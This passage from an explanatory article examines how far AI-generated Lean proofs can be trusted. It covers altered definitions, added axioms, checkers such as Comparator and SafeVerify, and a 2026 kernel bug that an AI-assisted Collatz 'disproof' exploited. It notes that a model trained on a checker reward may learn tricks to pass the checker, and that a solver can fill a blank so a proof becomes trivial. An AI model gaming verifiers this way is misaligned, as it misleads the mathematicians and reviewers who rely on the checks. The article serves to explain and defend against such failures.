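Buzzard gives two slightly different counts for the rest: about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code, as did 290 theorems. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, the commutative algebra problem mentioned earlier, claims to prove the full conjecture, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining papers would fail his tests, but people have not yet run all the tests.

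Someone who knows Lean can usually spot a missing theorem by reading the formal statement, but the Hodge conjecture shows why this can be hard. The conjecture is about spaces defined by polynomial equations. Certain algebraic objects, called Hodge classes, record information about the shape of such a space. Roughly, the conjecture is that every Hodge class comes from smaller spaces inside the original one that are also defined by polynomial equations.

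Stating this in Lean requires the cycle class map, which assigns a class to each of the smaller spaces. Mathlib doesn't have it, which is one reason the proposed formal statement needs over 10,000 lines of additional code. A mistake in those lines could change the meaning of the formal statement without Lean reporting an error. For example, if the map sent every smaller space to zero, the formal statement would become the false statement that every Hodge class is zero. A subtler mistake might produce a true statement that is much easier to prove than the conjecture. For the finite simple groups, the existence of a proof was some evidence that the definitions were right, but there is no such evidence for the Hodge conjecture's definitions because it is still open.

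Faulty statements also turn up in program verification. Ganguly and colleagues report that Eureka refuted 9 of the 600 claims in one benchmark. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the statements match their sources.

### A Lean proof that differs from the written one

Buzzard's questions don't cover whether the Lean proof follows the argument in the paper. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true either way. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's method needs the written argument to be correct, and a model can avoid a mistake in that argument by proving the theorem a different way in Lean.

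In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. They distinguish two tasks called autoformalisation. In the easier one, a model receives a correct formal statement and a prose proof, and succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts, so its success does not validate the prose proof. In the other, the model has to translate every definition, theorem and argument faithfully.

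They also prove that no algorithm can do the harder job in every case. Their measure, the Solvability Complexity Index, is roughly the number of nested limits a computation would need to reach the answer. Deciding whether a program ever stops, the standard unsolvable problem, has index 1, while resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose has no finite index. This rules out a method that works on every possible text, but it is little evidence of how often a good model mistranslates an ordinary paper. The mismatch they report in the Navier–Stokes proof is more useful evidence about current practice. It limits what we can conclude about the written proof from OpenAI's Lean code, but does not cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked.

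### Added axioms and altered statements

A file can compile and still prove less than it appears to. The author may have added an axiom that assumes part of the result. Rute wrote on the Lean forum in December 2025 that an axiom might be acceptable as a stand-in for an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalise, but that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean's `#print axioms` command reveals such additions. It doesn't reveal contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem, from which anything follows, or a change to a definition. Suppose a reviewer wants a proof of this:

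```
def ManyPrimes : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p

theorem many_primes : ManyPrimes := by
  sorry
```

`ManyPrimes` is defined to mean that there are infinitely many primes, that is, for every n there is a larger prime. If the submitted file instead defines it as `∃ p : ℕ, Nat.Prime p`, the theorem's statement looks the same but means only that a prime exists. In a project with thousands of definitions, such a change is easy to overlook.

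Comparator, which the organisation behind Lean developed for AI competitions, guards against this by comparing the submission with the reviewer's own trusted file, like the one above. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package directory, describes the procedure. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, exports the results, and checks that the theorem and every definition its statement depends on are the same in both. It then rejects any axiom the reviewer has not permitted, and finally runs the proof through the kernel again. The check is reliable only if the reviewer has not compiled the submission beforehand, because malicious code could have altered the trusted file.

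Comparator can't fully check a task that leaves a definition blank for the solver to complete. If the task is to fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to that answer, a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and Comparator accepts it. The tool's developers therefore require all such solutions to undergo a further check, possibly by a person.

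SafeVerify does a similar job to Comparator. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, it compares two compiled files, replays the submission in the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench's organisers have used it to verify some leaderboard results. Unlike Comparator, it loads compiled files directly. Comparator's developers avoid this because a sophisticated attacker could tamper with those files. By default, SafeVerify also doesn't recheck the files the submission imports.

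How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says the two blue check marks beside a finished theorem in the editor are enough for everyday work, but it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones and recommends Comparator for both. This caution is reasonable because a model trained with a checker reward may have learned tricks that get past the checker. Even after Comparator accepts a proof, according to the Lean Language Reference, one must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the tool and its sandbox work, that the kernels do not all share a bug, and that the trusted statement is right.

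### The kernel bug of July 2026

Researchers had long considered a bug in Lean's kernel very unlikely, but one turned up in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted Kumar's code, which contained no `sorry`, but the code exploited the kernel bug and proved nothing about the conjecture.

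De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel skipped a type check for some complicated data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers released a fix an hour after his report. Only code that bypasses Lean's usual checks and sends definitions straight to the kernel could trigger the bug, so a mathematician writing an ordinary proof was very unlikely to trigger it by accident.

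An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so the proof passed only in a version that was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

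Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He criticizes Lean's design, in which the kernel has to support complicated rules and check a stored record of the whole proof. He prefers systems that store no such record and let programs create theorems only through a small set of trusted rules.

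Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found several more mistakes, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. These flaws were exposed by a deliberate search and were not errors in a mathematician's proof, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the official one misses.

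### How far to trust Lean now

These were programming mistakes, and fixing them does not require changing Lean's logic. Hales begins his discussion of Lean's reliability with that logic, a form of type theory that differs from the set theory most mathematicians learn. As partial reassurance, he cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate set theory into this kind of type theory and how to translate one version of the type theory back. The second translation assumes that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. So if set theory with that assumption is consistent, the version of type theory that Werner studied is too.

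Hales values consistency and reliability most in mathematics, so the state of the software matters a great deal to him. According to *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), Huxiu's report on his post, the real concern he shares with Terence Tao is whether people can still understand why proofs work and trust the whole chain of verification once AI both writes and checks proofs at scale.

Soon after his post, Lean gained a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of the four, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof that its checking method is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

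Trusting the proof about con-leche is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent and doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the compiler risk, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. A false proof would now have to get past several kernels with different code and compilers, which is much harder than getting past one.

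Size may become a bigger problem. De Moura warns that the current way of running outside kernels won't scale to the largest projects. One repository already has over 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. Reviewers managed to run several checkers on the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in November, but independent checking may be hardest for much larger projects, whose code people are also least able to read themselves.

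### New, important and properly credited?

A theorem whose proof passes all of Buzzard's tests may still be old, trivial or someone else's idea. A kernel has no record of the mathematical literature, so it also accepts new proofs of known theorems. Mathematicians discovered only after the AlphaProof Nexus run that one of its Erdős results followed from an already published argument.

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues divide the evidence for a mathematical claim into six kinds. The table applies their framework to OpenAI's release.

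| Kind of evidence | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Whether the formal statement matches the claim | About 38 of 290 theorems with Lean have code that omits the main theorem |
| Correctness, and how much the check covers | About 45% of the papers have some Lean code |
| Methods and resources | An average of three hours of work by the models per result |
| Whether others can obtain and reproduce the work | The papers and Lean code are public, but the models were internal |
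| Human contribution and the origin of ideas | The only named author is "OpenAI" |
| Originality, importance and outside review | Experts have to judge each paper |

Lean mainly adds evidence that a proof is correct. It also makes part of the work easy to reproduce, since anyone with a large enough computer can recompile the code. Jiang and colleagues distinguish recompiling from rerunning the search for the proof and from reconstructing the argument independently. Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's search without the models, though they can still study the proofs.

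The missing names also make it harder to assign credit. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that listing a company as the author is highly unusual in mathematics, and he considers the anonymity intentional. A reader can't tell from the author line who chose the problems, guided the models or checked their work. Lean also can't settle disputes over credit, such as the one over whether key ideas in OpenAI's August results came from other researchers' unpublished work.

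Jiang and colleagues recommend recording the whole process, including the models, tools, resources and human interventions. They also distinguish four kinds of achievement that need different evidence: proving benchmark theorems, completing tasks in a repository, finishing a formalisation project and settling an open research question. Novelty hardly matters for a benchmark, but it is essential for an open question, as is a search of the earlier literature.

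### Relying on proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians are happy to let Lean do some of the checking. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes how he uses AI and Lean to verify his own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. If such checking becomes routine, mathematicians could build on a theorem without reading its proof, much as Mathlib's users already do, and would have more time for questions that can't be settled by a kernel. But Taylor can recognise a bad formal statement because he wrote the papers and knows what the theorems should state, whereas a reader of one of OpenAI's papers starts without that knowledge.

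Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards this as essentially an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. This is a high standard, since mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they had not read. Few can have worked through the 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups, for example. Lean replaces some of the trust in authors and referees with trust in a program that anyone can run. This is a better guarantee of correctness, but it doesn't give the user an understanding of the argument.

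In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026), a PhD student at Stanford, compares Lean-checked proofs that nobody can follow with programs that work although nobody can explain how. A neural network can beat a chess grandmaster, but nobody can read its chess ideas from the numbers inside it. Nesterov observes that people have accepted this in software, where a program is defined as something that runs. A mathematical proof is officially defined as a sequence of formal steps, but he notes that mathematicians have never strictly followed this definition when writing proofs. Lean makes the definition practical for long arguments, so mathematicians have to decide how much they value a proof that satisfies it but that nobody can follow.

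This choice has become urgent because models produce proofs so quickly. A mathematician reading one paper a week would need almost 14 years to read OpenAI's 722 papers. Huxiu reports that Tao wants mathematicians to care less about being the first to solve a problem and more about explaining results, building a community and opening new lines of research, an approach he calls "Math 2.0".

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) believe a coordinated effort to formalise mathematics could greatly expand mathematical exploration and discovery. But they are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, and think a poor effort would probably do lasting damage.

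Models may also help explain proofs. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mathstodon said that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts, but that a colleague had got a clearer version of one by asking Claude to rewrite it. A clearer paper would help people understand the proof, but the new prose could contain mistakes that the original Lean check would not cover.
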